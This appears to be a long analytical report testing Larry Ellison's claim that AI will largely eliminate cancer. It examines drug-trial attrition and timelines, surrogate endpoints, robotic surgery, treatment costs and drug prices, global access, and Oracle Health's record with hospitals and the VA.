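Most experimental cancer drugs fail. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an American trade association, and its research partners followed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and counted how many moved from each stage to the next. The table applies their cancer figures to 190 candidates entering phase 1. The durations are averages across all diseases.

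| Stage | Average duration | Cancer candidates that fail or stop | Left from 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 51% | 93 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 75% | 23 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 52% | 11 |
| Regulators' review | 1.3 years | 8% | 10 |
| Whole path | 10.5 years | 95% | 10 |

The overall success rate is 0.488 × 0.246 × 0.477 × 0.92, or 5.3%. At that rate, ten approvals would take an average of about 10 ÷ 0.053, or 190 candidates. A 90% chance of at least ten approvals would take nearly 270. Some candidates fail for business reasons, such as a company running out of money or a competitor's drug looking better.

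A candidate that was ready for human testing in December 2026 and moved at the average speed would finish phase 1 in spring 2029, phase 2 in autumn 2032 and phase 3 early in 2036. Regulators would approve it in about June 2037, eight months after Ellison's outer deadline.

Cancer drugs can move faster than this. A study of ten companies that each brought a first cancer drug to market found a median development time of 7.3 years, which would put approval in spring 2034. At the speed of daraxonrasib, the pancreatic cancer pill that took about four years, approval would come around the end of 2030. But both figures come from drugs that succeeded, and the best drugs tend to move fastest, so they are a poor guide to how an untested candidate will fare.

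AI could reduce the number of failures. If better choices of drug and patient doubled the phase 2 success rate to 49%, ten approvals would take about 95 candidates. If instead only the phase 1 success rate rose, to the 88% reported for AI-discovered molecules across all diseases, they would take about 105. Cancer drugs fail at the highest rate in phase 2, usually because they do not work well enough, so that phase has the most room for improvement.

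The FDA approved ten new cancer drugs between January and early October 2026, so another ten would not be many. Eliminating most cancers would take either far more drugs or a few that are far better than nearly all of those now reaching patients.

### Delays that software can shorten

Several steps in a trial do not involve waiting to see how patients fare. A hospital typically takes months to agree a contract and budget, obtain ethical approval and train staff before it can enrol anyone. Staff then have to copy results from patients' records into the trial's database, and monitors check them for mistakes. After the last patient visit, resolving errors commonly takes another month or more before statisticians can begin their analysis.

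Slow recruitment can also end a trial early. About one in five adult cancer trials registered in the United States between 2005 and 2011 ended without being completed, according to one review, and poor recruitment was the most common reason. Software that finds patients sooner could help some trials reach completion and speed up others.

Oracle is working on such tasks. On 18 November it released AI agents that monitor trials, look for the causes of delays and suggest what to do next. According to Oracle's announcement, only early adopters can use them, and a person must approve each action. Oracle plans to add data management, which includes much of the checking and correcting, but has not yet done so.

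Software cannot speed up the wait to see whether patients relapse or die. How long that takes depends on the number of deaths or relapses, which statisticians call events, needed to separate a real effect from chance. If h is the hazard ratio, a trial with two equal groups needs about

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln h)²

events. The 1.96 sets the usual limit on false positives, and the 1.28 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting the effect. A drug that cuts risk by 30% has h = 0.7, so the trial needs about 330 events.

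The next table compares two imaginary trials of such a drug. One enrols 600 people with advanced cancer, who live for a median of 12 months with standard care. The other enrols 2,000 people after surgery for early cancer, of whom about 5% relapse each year with standard care.

| Trial | Time to recruit | Time to 330 events |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer | 30 months | 33 months |
| Advanced cancer | 15 months | 24 months |
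| Early cancer | 24 months | 63 months |
| Early cancer | 12 months | 57 months |

Recruiting patients twice as fast shortens a trial in advanced cancer by nine months, more than a quarter of its length. It shortens a 63-month trial in early cancer by only six months, because most of that time is spent waiting for relapses. Ellison's plan would therefore help least with treatments meant to prevent a cancer from returning, such as the personalised vaccines he has promoted.

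The same formula also helps Ellison's case, because a drug that halves the risk needs only about 88 events. In the early cancer trial with fast recruitment, researchers would have them after about 20 months instead of 57. If AI produced drugs dramatically better than today's, researchers could prove it much sooner, even though relapses would be rarer. Imatinib, the leukaemia drug that transformed survival, went from its first patient in 1998 to FDA approval in 2001.

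Oracle also proposes to replace some control patients with records of past patients. In January 2026, it introduced a platform with more than 129 million patient records, with names removed, although people who used several health systems may appear more than once (Oracle, 2026). One use is to build synthetic control arms, in which researchers compare people taking a new drug with similar past patients instead of recruiting a control group. A company could then recruit perhaps half as many people, and none of them would have to receive the older treatment.

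But trial volunteers are often fitter than other patients with the same diagnosis, and records may not show the difference. A useless drug could then appear to extend life. Regulators have accepted this kind of comparison mainly for rare diseases or drugs with very large effects. Researchers would still have to wait to see what happened to the people who took the new drug.

### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

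Researchers usually avoid a long wait by measuring a surrogate endpoint, an earlier outcome that stands in for what patients care about, mainly living longer or feeling better. The most common surrogate endpoints in cancer trials are the response rate and progression-free survival, which is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company can sell the drug at once but must run a confirmatory trial. If that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. One analysis of cancer trials estimated that researchers finish about 11 months sooner when they measure progression-free survival instead of overall survival, and about 19 months sooner when they measure the response rate. A company that can also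 postpone phase 3 until after approval saves much more time.

This faster approval leaves patients less certain that a drug will help them live longer. Bishal Gyawali and colleagues examined 93 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs granted between 1992 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19 of them, or 20%. Many of the other trials had again measured only a surrogate, and some had not finished.

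A 2024 analysis in *JAMA* allowed more time for results, following 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43%. The FDA nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, often because the drug had delayed tumour growth. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn ten, and the other seven were unresolved.

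A drug may extend life even when its trial shows no survival benefit, because patients in the control group of many trials switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a gain. Patients may also value a delay in tumour growth if it postpones pain or chemotherapy. Still, eliminating most cancers would require drugs that clearly help people live longer, and these approvals do not reliably identify them.

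Bevacizumab (Avastin) is the best-known cautionary example. The FDA gave it accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer in 2008, after a trial in which it increased the median time before the cancer grew from about six months to nearly twelve. In later trials, the delay was shorter and survival did not improve, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011. Meanwhile, women taking it had faced risks such as severe bleeding and heart failure. Several drugs that block PI3K, an enzyme involved in cell growth, delayed the progression of blood cancers, but longer follow-up suggested that patients who took them were more likely to die than those who did not.

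Surrogates vary greatly in how well they predict survival. In 2015 Vinay Prasad, the oncologist who later answered Ellison's 48-hour claim, reviewed studies of cancer surrogates and found that about half of the correlations with survival were weak. Some cancers have better surrogates. In April 2024, FDA advisers voted unanimously to accept tests for minimal residual disease, the few cancer cells left after treatment, as grounds for accelerated approval in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Many people with myeloma now live for a decade or more, so trials that measure survival have become very slow. AI might find more surrogates of this quality, but researchers would have to check each one against survival data from completed trials.

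### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have recently focused on shortening their own reviews. In June 2025, the FDA introduced national priority vouchers, which aim to cut its review time to one or two months, from the usual 10 to 12. Daraxonrasib received one that October. In the worked example, a two-month review would bring approval forward from June 2037 to spring 2036, just inside Ellison's deadline. But the FDA gives vouchers only to selected drugs, and it could not easily review every application this quickly without many more reviewers.

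In February 2026, the FDA's leaders said that one major trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough to approve a drug. The agency had traditionally expected two. The change will help most in fields other than cancer, because regulators have long approved many cancer drugs after a single trial. In Britain, new trial rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 put into law a single application for approval by the regulator and an ethics committee, which should help researchers open trials sooner.

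Other changes make the evidence requirements stricter. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and the FDA's draft guidance in January 2025 explained what counts as under way. In August 2025, the agency proposed that all randomised cancer trials track overall survival, even when it is not the main endpoint, to detect whether a drug shortens lives.

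The candidate that entered trials in December 2026 could reach patients by about mid-2033 if it received accelerated approval after phase 2. If its confirmatory trial began in autumn 2032 and took the average 3.3 years, the results would arrive early in 2036, in the last year of Ellison's decade. Until then, doctors would be prescribing the drug without knowing whether it helped people live longer.

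## Robotic surgery and the cost of treatment

Surgery is already the main cure for many solid tumours, and it needs no new drug. Ellison expects robots to do it almost perfectly and more cheaply, by cutting out only the cancerous cells. He was more specific in October 2025, when he said, according to Constellation Research, that surgical robots have microscopic vision and can "cut between a layer of healthy cells and a layer of cancer cells". Surgeons would then no longer need to remove tissue in layers and check each layer under a microscope.

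### How surgical robots work today

The most common surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon makes every cut by moving two hand controls at a console near the patient, while watching a magnified three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the body. The robot's arms copy those movements through incisions about a centimetre long, scaling them down and filtering out tremor.

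Surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations with da Vinci robots worldwide in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). Keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments has been more common, making up three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations in a sample of American hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019.

Engineers describe surgical robots by how much of the work they do without a surgeon. The table uses the range given in *ArthroCut* (2026), a paper on robotic knee surgery.

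| Degree of autonomy | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The surgeon controls every movement | da Vinci |
| Shared control | Surgeon and robot divide the work | A robot that steers the camera |
| Conditional autonomy | The robot carries out a task under supervision | Stitching of pig intestine |
| Full autonomy | The robot operates without a surgeon | None in routine use |

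Nearly all robots in hospitals belong near the top of this table. Audrey Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 and found that 86% only assisted the surgeon. The most independent 6% could propose a plan and carry it out once the surgeon approved.

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes a humanoid robot removing the gallbladders of two live pigs, but a senior surgeon teleoperated it from a console throughout.

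### Autonomous operations so far

The best-known autonomous result came from Johns Hopkins University in July 2025. Ji Woong Kim and colleagues trained a system called SRT-H on about 17 hours of recorded gallbladder surgery on pig organs. One part of the software uses the camera image to generate an instruction in ordinary language, such as to clip the duct, and another part turns it into movements. The robot then clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders that were not in its training data, completing all 17 steps on each without a person taking over. It was slower than a surgeon, but it corrected its own mistakes several times per operation.

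Those organs were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. In September 2026, Yee and colleagues in Seoul had a robot remove the appendix from live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, and trained the robot's software on the recordings. The robot, which cut with an electrical instrument, completed the operation in three of four new rabbits. The surgeon had to press a key to indicate which phase came next, because the software meant to recognise the phases failed with the camera used in the live operations.

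*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment for cancer. The group, also led from Johns Hopkins, built a robot that cut tumours out of eight model kidneys made of hydrogel, a soft material that imitates tissue. In earlier experiments, robots had mostly made only the first cuts at the surface. Three teams had removed a whole tumour-like mass, but each avoided the deep cut underneath the tumour, which is the hardest part. One robot, for example, peeled a rubber tumour off a soft pad.

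The deep cut is hard because the tissue bends and the tumour disappears from view as the robot lifts it. Kilmer and colleagues used a CT scan of each kidney to simulate thousands of ways it might deform and open during the operation. They trained a neural network on these simulations to estimate the hidden tumour's position from the shape of the visible surface. After each cut, a depth camera measures the surface again, the network updates its estimate, and a person approves the next cut.

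All 77 cuts stayed clear of the tumours. The planned layer of healthy tissue around each tumour was 6 millimetres thick, and the average error was 1.61 millimetres. That is impressive for surgery on a soft organ, but a human cell is typically 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre across, so the error spans roughly 80 to 160 cells. The robot estimates the tumour's position from a scan made before the operation and does not detect individual cells.

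Robots have performed some tasks automatically in living patients for decades. Kilmer and colleagues date autonomous surgery to 1991, when a robot called PROBOT trimmed enlarged prostates. Other machines now mill bone for artificial joints, and the AquaBeam robot removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after a surgeon has marked the area on an ultrasound image. AquaBeam's maker has begun a randomised trial comparing it with full removal of the prostate in men with early cancer. In August 2026 neurosurgeons in London used an AI tool while removing a tumour from the base of a man's brain (Landymore, 2026, *Doctors Just Used AI to Perform Brain Surgery*), but they performed the operation themselves.

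Robot autonomy will probably reach most cancer surgery later than other kinds. In the *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026), specialists expected it to come first to standardised operations on rigid anatomy, such as joint replacement, and more gradually where tissue deforms or bleeds. One reason, according to *SurgAM* (2026), is that even advanced systems typically track markers or match the anatomy to a plan without recognising the tissue, so unexpected changes can mislead them. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), the robot's task in a live animal was to keep a camera pointed at the instruments while a surgeon retrieved gauze pads by hand.

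### Seeing cancer cells during surgery

Surgeons cannot usually see where a tumour ends, so they remove a margin of healthy tissue around it. A pathologist then examines the outer surface of the removed tissue under a microscope. If cancer cells reach that surface, some probably remain in the patient. Kilmer and colleagues point out that the result can take hours or days, by which time the operation is over.

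The layer-by-layer method that Ellison wants to replace is already used for skin cancer, where it is called Mohs surgery. The surgeon removes a thin layer, checks it under a microscope while the patient waits, and cuts again only where cancer remains. A Dutch randomised trial compared it with ordinary surgery for basal cell carcinoma of the face, a common cancer that rarely spreads. Among patients whose tumour had come back after earlier treatment, 3.9% had another recurrence within ten years of Mohs surgery, against 13.5% after ordinary surgery. Checking cells during an operation can prevent recurrences, at least in a cancer where the surgeon can easily reach the tumour's whole edge.

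Surgeons can use dyes that make tumours glow. Before surgery for glioma, a common type of brain tumour, patients can drink 5-ALA, which the tumour cells convert into a substance that glows pink under blue light. In a German randomised trial published in 2006, surgeons removed all of the tumour visible on a scan in 65% of patients given the dye and 36% of those who were not. After six months, 41% of patients given the dye were alive without progression, compared with 21% of the others. Overall survival did not differ significantly, because glioma cells spread through healthy brain well beyond the part that glows.

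Dyes also miss cancer and light up healthy tissue. In an American trial of pegulicianine, a dye for breast cancer, surgeons removed the tumour as usual, then looked for a glow in the cavity. They found leftover cancer in 27 of 357 women (7.6%). But the dye detected only 49% of the margins that contained cancer, and 15% of the clean ones gave a false signal. A robot that followed the glow would leave some cancer behind and cut out healthy tissue elsewhere. Light from near-infrared dyes also passes through only a few millimetres of tissue, and Kilmer and colleagues say its brightness cannot reliably indicate how deep the tumour lies.

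AI is most useful here for reading microscope images of fresh tissue. During brain surgery, a system called FastGlioma analyses small samples from the edge of the cavity. A laser microscope images them without the usual freezing and staining, and the software estimates within about ten seconds how much cancer each sample contains. In a 2024 *Nature* study by its developers, FastGlioma missed high-risk leftover tumour 3.8% of the time, compared with about 25% for the usual scans and dyes. The study did not test whether patients lived longer, and the surgeon still has to choose where to take the samples.

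Doctors can also see single cells inside a patient with small microscopes on probes, but each view covers very little tissue. One probe for brain surgery shows an area of about 0.5 by 0.25 millimetres. A round tumour four centimetres across has a surface of about 50 square centimetres, which would take 40,000 such views. At one view a second, the robot would need 11 hours, not counting the time to clear blood from the lens or look below the surface. Software can analyse images about as fast as a microscope takes them, so Ellison's robot depends mainly on faster microscopes with a wider field of view. Such microscopes are physically possible, but better AI alone will not produce them.

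### How many more patients better surgery could cure

Surgery works best when the cancer has not spread. It already cures most early cancers of the bowel, breast, kidney and skin, and many early lung cancers, so a more precise robot could improve results only to a limited extent. Kilmer and colleagues cite a figure of 5.5% for the share of partial kidney removals that leave cancer at the cut edge. A perfect robot would therefore help at most about one in 18 patients who have this operation, and fewer in practice, because many patients with cancer left at the edge never relapse.

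Breast cancer trials give an estimate of how many deaths better local treatment prevents. The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group pooled 17 randomised trials in which nearly 11,000 women had surgery to remove only the tumour, with or without radiotherapy afterwards. Radiotherapy kills cancer cells that the surgeon left in the breast, so it does roughly what Ellison expects of his robot. It cut recurrences over ten years from 35% to 19%, and deaths from breast cancer over 15 years from 25% to 21%. That is about one death prevented for every four recurrences prevented. In most of the other cases, either later treatment would have worked or the cancer had already spread before the operation.

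That early spread also limits what surgery can do for metastatic cancer. Someone with cancer in the liver, lungs and bones may have thousands of deposits, most of them too small to find. An American trial tested whether removing the original tumour helps anyway. It included 256 women whose metastatic breast cancer was under control after drug treatment. Researchers randomly assigned them either to continue with drugs alone or to have surgery on the breast tumour, usually followed by radiotherapy. After three years, 68% of each group were alive.

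When bowel cancer has spread to only a few places in the liver, surgeons can sometimes remove all the tumours, and at one large American hospital about one such patient in six was alive ten years later. Better imaging and steadier instruments might make more people eligible for this surgery. But blood cancers, which are close to a tenth of new American cancer cases, have no tumour to cut out. And most patients who have surgery for pancreatic cancer relapse, often in the liver, even when the pathologist finds no cancer at the edges of the removed tissue.

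### Robotic and conventional surgery compared

Randomised trials of today's surgical robots test part of Ellison's argument, although an autonomous robot might perform differently. The da Vinci already gives surgeons a magnified view and finer control, so if a lack of precision were the main obstacle to curing cancer, patients in these trials should have better cancer outcomes when surgeons use the robot.

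| Trial and cancer | Patients | Outcome | Robot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL, rectum | 1,240 | Local recurrence within 3 years | 1.6% | 4.0%, keyhole |
| ROLARR, rectum | 471 | Cancer at the cut edge | 5.1% | 6.3%, keyhole |
| RAZOR, bladder | 350 | No progression after 2 years | 72.3% | 71.6%, open |

REAL, a Chinese trial in rectal cancer, had the best result for robots. The rectum lies deep in a narrow pelvis, where jointed instruments have an obvious advantage. After three years, 87.2% of patients in the robot group were alive and free of cancer, against 83.4% in the comparison group, although overall survival was similar. The differences in the other two trials could easily be due to chance.

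Minimally invasive surgery had worse results than open surgery in LACC, a trial of 631 women with early cervical cancer, although many surgeons had assumed it was at least as safe. Researchers assigned each woman to one of the two methods, and surgeons used a robot in about one in six of the minimally invasive operations. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the women who had open surgery were free of cancer, compared with 86.0% of those who had minimally invasive surgery. More women also died after minimally invasive surgery. Surgeons may have spread cancer cells with the instrument they used to move the womb, or with the gas that inflates the abdomen, but nobody is certain. Because few of the operations were robotic, the trial provides little evidence about robotic surgery in particular.

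Robotic surgery has other benefits. In a British trial of bladder removal, patients who had robotic surgery spent slightly more of the next 90 days at home and had fewer blood clots and wound problems. In an Australian trial of prostate removal, however, urinary and sexual function were similar after two years whether surgeons used a robot or operated through an open cut.

### The cost of an operation

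Ellison bases his argument about cost on the example of a house that would be 80% cheaper if robots replaced the labour. Or-El also reports Ellison saying that the seller would still make a profit, but the price would no longer be four times the cost of the materials.

The sum works only if robots replace all the labour and cost nothing themselves. In general, if labour is a share L of the total, robots replace a share a of that labour, and the robots add a cost r (as a share of the old total), then

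saving = L × a − r

Ellison took L as 0.8, a as 1 and r as zero. The table gives rough American figures for a three-hour robotic operation to remove a kidney tumour, with two nights in hospital. The operating room and robot costs come from estimates by Christopher Childers and Melinda Maggard-Gibbons, who found that Californian hospitals spent about $37 per minute of operating room time in 2014, including $13 to $14 on staff. The other figures are rounded approximations.

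| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Surgeon and anaesthetist | $2,500 |
| Nurses and other operating room staff | $2,400 |
| Other operating room costs | $4,200 |
| Robot, upkeep and instruments | $3,600 |
| Two nights in hospital | $6,000 |
| Total | $18,700 |

Replacing the surgeon and anaesthetist at no extra cost would save 13%, and replacing everyone in the operating room would save 26%. If staff account for half the cost of the nights on the ward, replacing them too would bring the saving to 42%. The American Hospital Association puts labour at 56% of all hospital costs, so even eliminating all labour would save less than Ellison's 80%.

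So far, robots have added to the cost of surgery because they have not replaced any staff. The $3,600 in the table is more than a hospital pays the nurses and technicians in the room. Robots could become cheaper as competitors to Intuitive enter the market, and mass-produced general-purpose robots might one day cost much less than specialised ones. An autonomous robot could also work at night, and if it caused fewer complications, patients would go home sooner. These savings are plausible, but a hospital would pass them on to patients only if competition or insurers forced it to.

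Hatoni reports that Ellison expects AI to dramatically improve the cost of care generally, and his company makes a better case for savings outside the operating room than in it. Oracle's *Healthcare Isn't Just Expensive, It's Broken* (2026) blames high costs on scattered data, manual work and complicated administration. Estimates commonly put administration at 15% to 30% of American health spending, so the potential savings are large. Oracle is also working with a company called Theator on AI that would write the report of each operation. Surgeons often write these from memory, sometimes days later, and one study found that such reports were only 72.8% accurate. Automating them would save surgeons some time and improve the records, but would barely change the total in the table.

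Cheaper care can also increase total spending, because people use more of it. PitchBook's *AI will deliver care to billions and break the system* (2026), an analysis for investors, expects AI to make diagnosis almost free and send many more patients for treatment. It forecasts higher medical costs for five to seven years before any savings, a period that would include Ellison's first deadline, October 2031. Such a long-range estimate is speculative, but the mechanism is familiar from screening, where every extra positive result adds the cost of follow-up scans and biopsies.

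### The price of a cancer drug

Ellison's calculation about houses hardly applies to most drugs, because manufacturing accounts for little of their price. Andrew Hill and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a year's supply of the leukaemia drug imatinib could sell for $128 to $216 as a mass-produced generic. The American price at the time was about $106,000. If robots made the tablets at no cost and the company passed on all of the saving, the price would fall by about 0.2%.

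A company with a patent sets its price by what insurers and governments will pay. Reuters calculated that the median list price of new medicines for all diseases launched in the United States in 2024 was more than $370,000 a year. Adagrasib, a lung cancer pill, launched at $19,750 a month in 2022. Amtagvi, a melanoma treatment made from the patient's own immune cells, launched at $515,000 for a single course in 2024. Insurers usually negotiate discounts on drugs like adagrasib, so companies receive less than the list price for them.

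A drug's price can vary widely between countries. Toripalimab, an antibody that works much like Keytruda, went on sale in the United States in early 2024 at about $8,900 a vial. In China, where it competed with several similar drugs and the government negotiated the price, a vial cost about $280.

Companies defend high prices by pointing to the cost of development, including trials and the many candidates that fail. AI could reduce that cost, but prices would not necessarily fall. Olivier Wouters and colleagues compared development spending with the prices of 60 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018 and found no association between the two. Cheaper development might still help by making drugs for rare cancers worth developing and by bringing more competitors to market.

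Competition from generics lowers prices much more reliably. An FDA analysis found that prices fell by 39% with one generic manufacturer, 54% with two, 79% with four and more than 95% with six or more. The price of imatinib also fell after its American patent protection ended in 2016, and by 2022 an online pharmacy was selling a month's supply for less than $50.

Generics usually arrive too late for Ellison's timetable. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, but companies file long before approval, so a new drug typically has 12 to 14 years on the market without generic competition. A drug approved in October 2031 would keep its monopoly until about 2043 to 2045. Governments can lower prices sooner. The United States now negotiates some prices for Medicare, its insurance programme for older people, and from January 2027 Medicare's price for Ibrance, a breast cancer pill, will be half the earlier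 list price. But a negotiated price generally takes effect at least nine years after approval for a pill and 13 for an antibody.

Ellison's reasoning fits personalised treatments better, because technicians have to make each one separately. In CAR-T therapy, for example, a laboratory alters a patient's own immune cells so that they attack a blood cancer. American versions cost roughly $400,000 or more. ImmunoACT, an Indian company, sells a version for about $50,000, partly because labour and production are cheaper in India. Automated production could bring similar savings elsewhere, and may also do so for personalised cancer vaccines.

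### Access in poorer countries

Ellison promised that treatment would reach people everywhere, and a robot surgeon could make the greatest difference by widening access to surgery. A *Lancet Oncology* commission estimated in 2015 that about 80% of people with cancer need surgery at some point, but that fewer than a quarter worldwide get safe, affordable and timely operations. Low-income countries have about 0.7 specialist surgeons, anaesthetists and obstetricians for every 100,000 people, compared with about 57 in rich countries. Training enough specialists would take decades, whereas a factory could build robots much faster.

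Surgeons can already operate on patients on another continent. In June 2025 Vipul Patel, in Florida, controlled a robot in Angola to remove a cancer patient's prostate. The operation still required an equipped operating room, a reliable connection and a local team ready to take over.

More surgeons, human or robotic, would not remove all the danger. The GlobalSurg collaboration followed nearly 16,000 patients after cancer surgery in 82 countries. The odds of dying within 30 days of bowel cancer surgery were between four and five times as high in low-income and lower-middle-income countries as in rich countries, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as the stage of the cancer. Complications were about as common in both groups, but patients in poorer countries were much more likely to die of them because their hospitals often lacked the scanners, intensive care and staff to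 treat a leak or an infection in time.

Low prices do not guarantee access to medicines either. Researchers asked oncologists in 82 countries which cancer drugs they considered most important and whether patients could get them. Most of the top ten were old, cheap generics. Yet only 9% to 54% of oncologists in poorer countries said a given drug was available to everyone without a serious cost to the patient. In rich countries, the range was 68% to 94%.

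HIV treatment is the best precedent for the change Ellison describes. In 2000 a year of combination therapy cost more than $10,000. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year, and the standard combination now costs less than $40 a year in poorer countries. Donors paid for clinics and tests as well as tablets, and patent holders eventually licensed newer drugs to generic companies. Similar licensing has begun for cancer drugs. In 2022 Novartis agreed to let generic companies supply nilotinib, a successor to imatinib, in seven middle-income countries. But HIV patients nearly everywhere can take the same few tablets, while someone with cancer may need a biopsy, a genetic test, an operation and several drugs chosen for that tumour.

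## Ellison's health companies and research institutes

Ellison has funded medical research since the late 1990s and has sold records software to hospitals since 2022 through Oracle Health, by far the largest of his health ventures. He has therefore had time and money to work on some of the problems he expects AI to solve. He funds a cancer institute in Los Angeles and a research company in Oxford, and he co-founded a cancer software company that has since closed.

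### Oracle Health

Oracle bought Cerner for $28.3 billion in June 2022. It wanted to expand further in health care and boost its cloud business, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle Health debuts AI-powered EHR designed as a 'voice-first' solution*. Cerner's medical records software suits both aims because hospitals produce huge amounts of data and pay every year to have it stored and processed.

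Ellison also wanted to combine the records. At an Oracle conference in Nashville in October 2024, he complained that a hospital could tell from his credit card that he could afford care, but had no sure way to find his medical history in an emergency. "We have to unify all of that healthcare data," he said, according to Oracle's account. The complaint is fair, and it applies to cancer. A patient may have a biopsy at one hospital, radiotherapy at another and blood tests at a local clinic, and researchers who want to know why a treatment failed need all three sets of records.

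Since the purchase, though, Oracle has been losing hospital customers. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* gives estimates of each supplier's market share for 2025 from KLAS Research, an American firm that interviews hospitals about their software.

| Supplier | Share of US acute care hospitals |
|---|---|
| Epic | 43.7% |
| Oracle Health | 21.9% |
| Meditech | 14.7% |
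| TruBridge | 7.6% |
| Altera | 2.9% |
| Others | 9.2% |

Cerner had 25% of the market in 2020. Oracle lost a net 56 hospitals in 2025, the largest loss of any supplier for the third year running. Only two large hospital groups chose a new system for their whole organisation that year, and both chose Epic.

Many of the remaining customers are unhappy. Millennium, the older system that Oracle acquired with Cerner, had the lowest score of any product ranked in KLAS's 2026 ratings. In KLAS's sample, 30% of customers said Oracle was not part of their long-term plans, and another 35% said they might leave or wanted to leave but couldn't. KLAS mentions repeated layoffs and changes of direction since the purchase. Oracle declined to give KLAS a list of its new contracts, so KLAS may have missed some gains, but probably not enough to reverse the trend.

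These figures explain the October keynote. Oracle is unlikely to persuade hospitals that use Epic to replace it, so selling them modules that work alongside Epic is a sensible way to reach the largest part of the market.

Oracle has also written a records system from scratch, which doctors can operate by voice. It launched in August 2025 for outpatient clinics only. A year later, Hughes (2026), in *Oracle launches AI-driven patient portal*, reported that the system was still only for outpatient clinics, with a hospital version due by the end of 2026. On 16 November, Oracle announced that Shore Medical Center in New Jersey would adopt the new system across its hospital and clinics, according to WebWire's *New Jersey-based Shore Medical Center and Shore Physicians Group Select Oracle*. Shore was already an Oracle customer, so the deal did not take a hospital from Epic.

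Unifying records also requires hospitals to trust whoever holds them. In early 2025 hackers got into old Cerner servers that Oracle had not yet moved to its own cloud. By July 2026 the list of affected health systems had grown to 25 (Bruce, 2026, *Oracle Health in the last 30 days*).

### The records system for US veterans

When Oracle bought Cerner, it also took on Cerner's biggest customer problem, a contract with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides care to more than 9 million veterans. The VA had signed the ten-year contract, worth up to $10 billion, in 2018 to replace its decades-old records system. The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched in October 2020, and four more sites followed in 2022. The VA stopped the rollout in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians said the new system was not meeting expectations.

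The first five sites had 360 major faults, including outages and severe slowdowns, according to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026). The department's inspector general reported in 2022 that the system had sent more than 11,000 orders for care at Spokane to a queue that staff did not know existed, and that VA reviewers had linked 149 cases of harm to the queue. A lost order could be for a scan that would have found a cancer.

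Oracle inherited most of this trouble from Cerner, which had signed the contract and switched on at least three of the five sites before Oracle bought it. Under a contract renegotiated in 2023, Oracle pays penalties when the system fails to meet its targets, and the VA decides each year whether to renew. Staff opinion has improved from a very low level. The share of surveyed users who disagreed that the system enabled high-quality care fell from 78% in 2022 to 47% in September 2024, according to GovCIO Media's *Department of Veterans Affairs EHR Rollout Tracker*. Only 13% agreed that it made them as efficient as possible, up from 5%.

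In *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, Harris (2026) told a congressional committee in September that the VA had committed $13.84 billion to the project by early 2025, including $5.85 billion for the records contract itself. A 2022 estimate put the cost of installing the system and running it for 15 years at $49.8 billion. Harris's office, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal spending for Congress. It has asked the VA for an updated estimate and a proper schedule but has received neither. By August 2026 the VA had fully carried out only four of the office's 18 recommendations.

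The VA has nevertheless sped up the work. The head of Oracle Health said in written testimony to Congress that the department would finish by 2031 (Verma, 2025). The table shows the pace this requires.

| Period | New sites | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | 6 | 6 |
| 2026, planned | 13 | 19 |
| 2027, planned | 26 | 45 |
| 2028–2031, needed | About 125 | About 170 |

Eight of the 13 sites planned for 2026 had switched by June. After 2027 the VA would have to average about 31 a year.

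If the VA keeps to that schedule, a single health system will have taken 13 years to replace its records software, finishing at about Ellison's first deadline. The comparison is a little harsh on Oracle, because the VA uses Millennium rather than Oracle's new product, and adding one module to a hospital's existing system should be much easier than replacing the system. Large organisations can also replace their systems faster than the VA, as the Defense Department installed the same software between 2017 and March 2024. But Ellison's plan to unify medical records would involve thousands of hospitals with different software and different owners, and no single department controls them all.

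### The oncology module

Oracle introduced its cancer software on 23 September 2026 at its annual health summit in Orlando. *Oracle Unveils New Oncology EHR With Embedded AI* (Kobus-McAllister, 2026) describes a records system that combines patients' information with AI and advice for doctors throughout treatment.

Cancer departments need special software partly because chemotherapy is complicated to prescribe. A patient may receive several drugs on different days of a three-week cycle, for months, in doses that depend on body size, kidney function and the latest blood count. Surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and others also meet as a tumour board to agree on a treatment plan. According to Smith, Ellison said in Las Vegas that Oracle's module would find the cancer staff, the tumour board and each patient's latest laboratory results once a hospital had switched it on.

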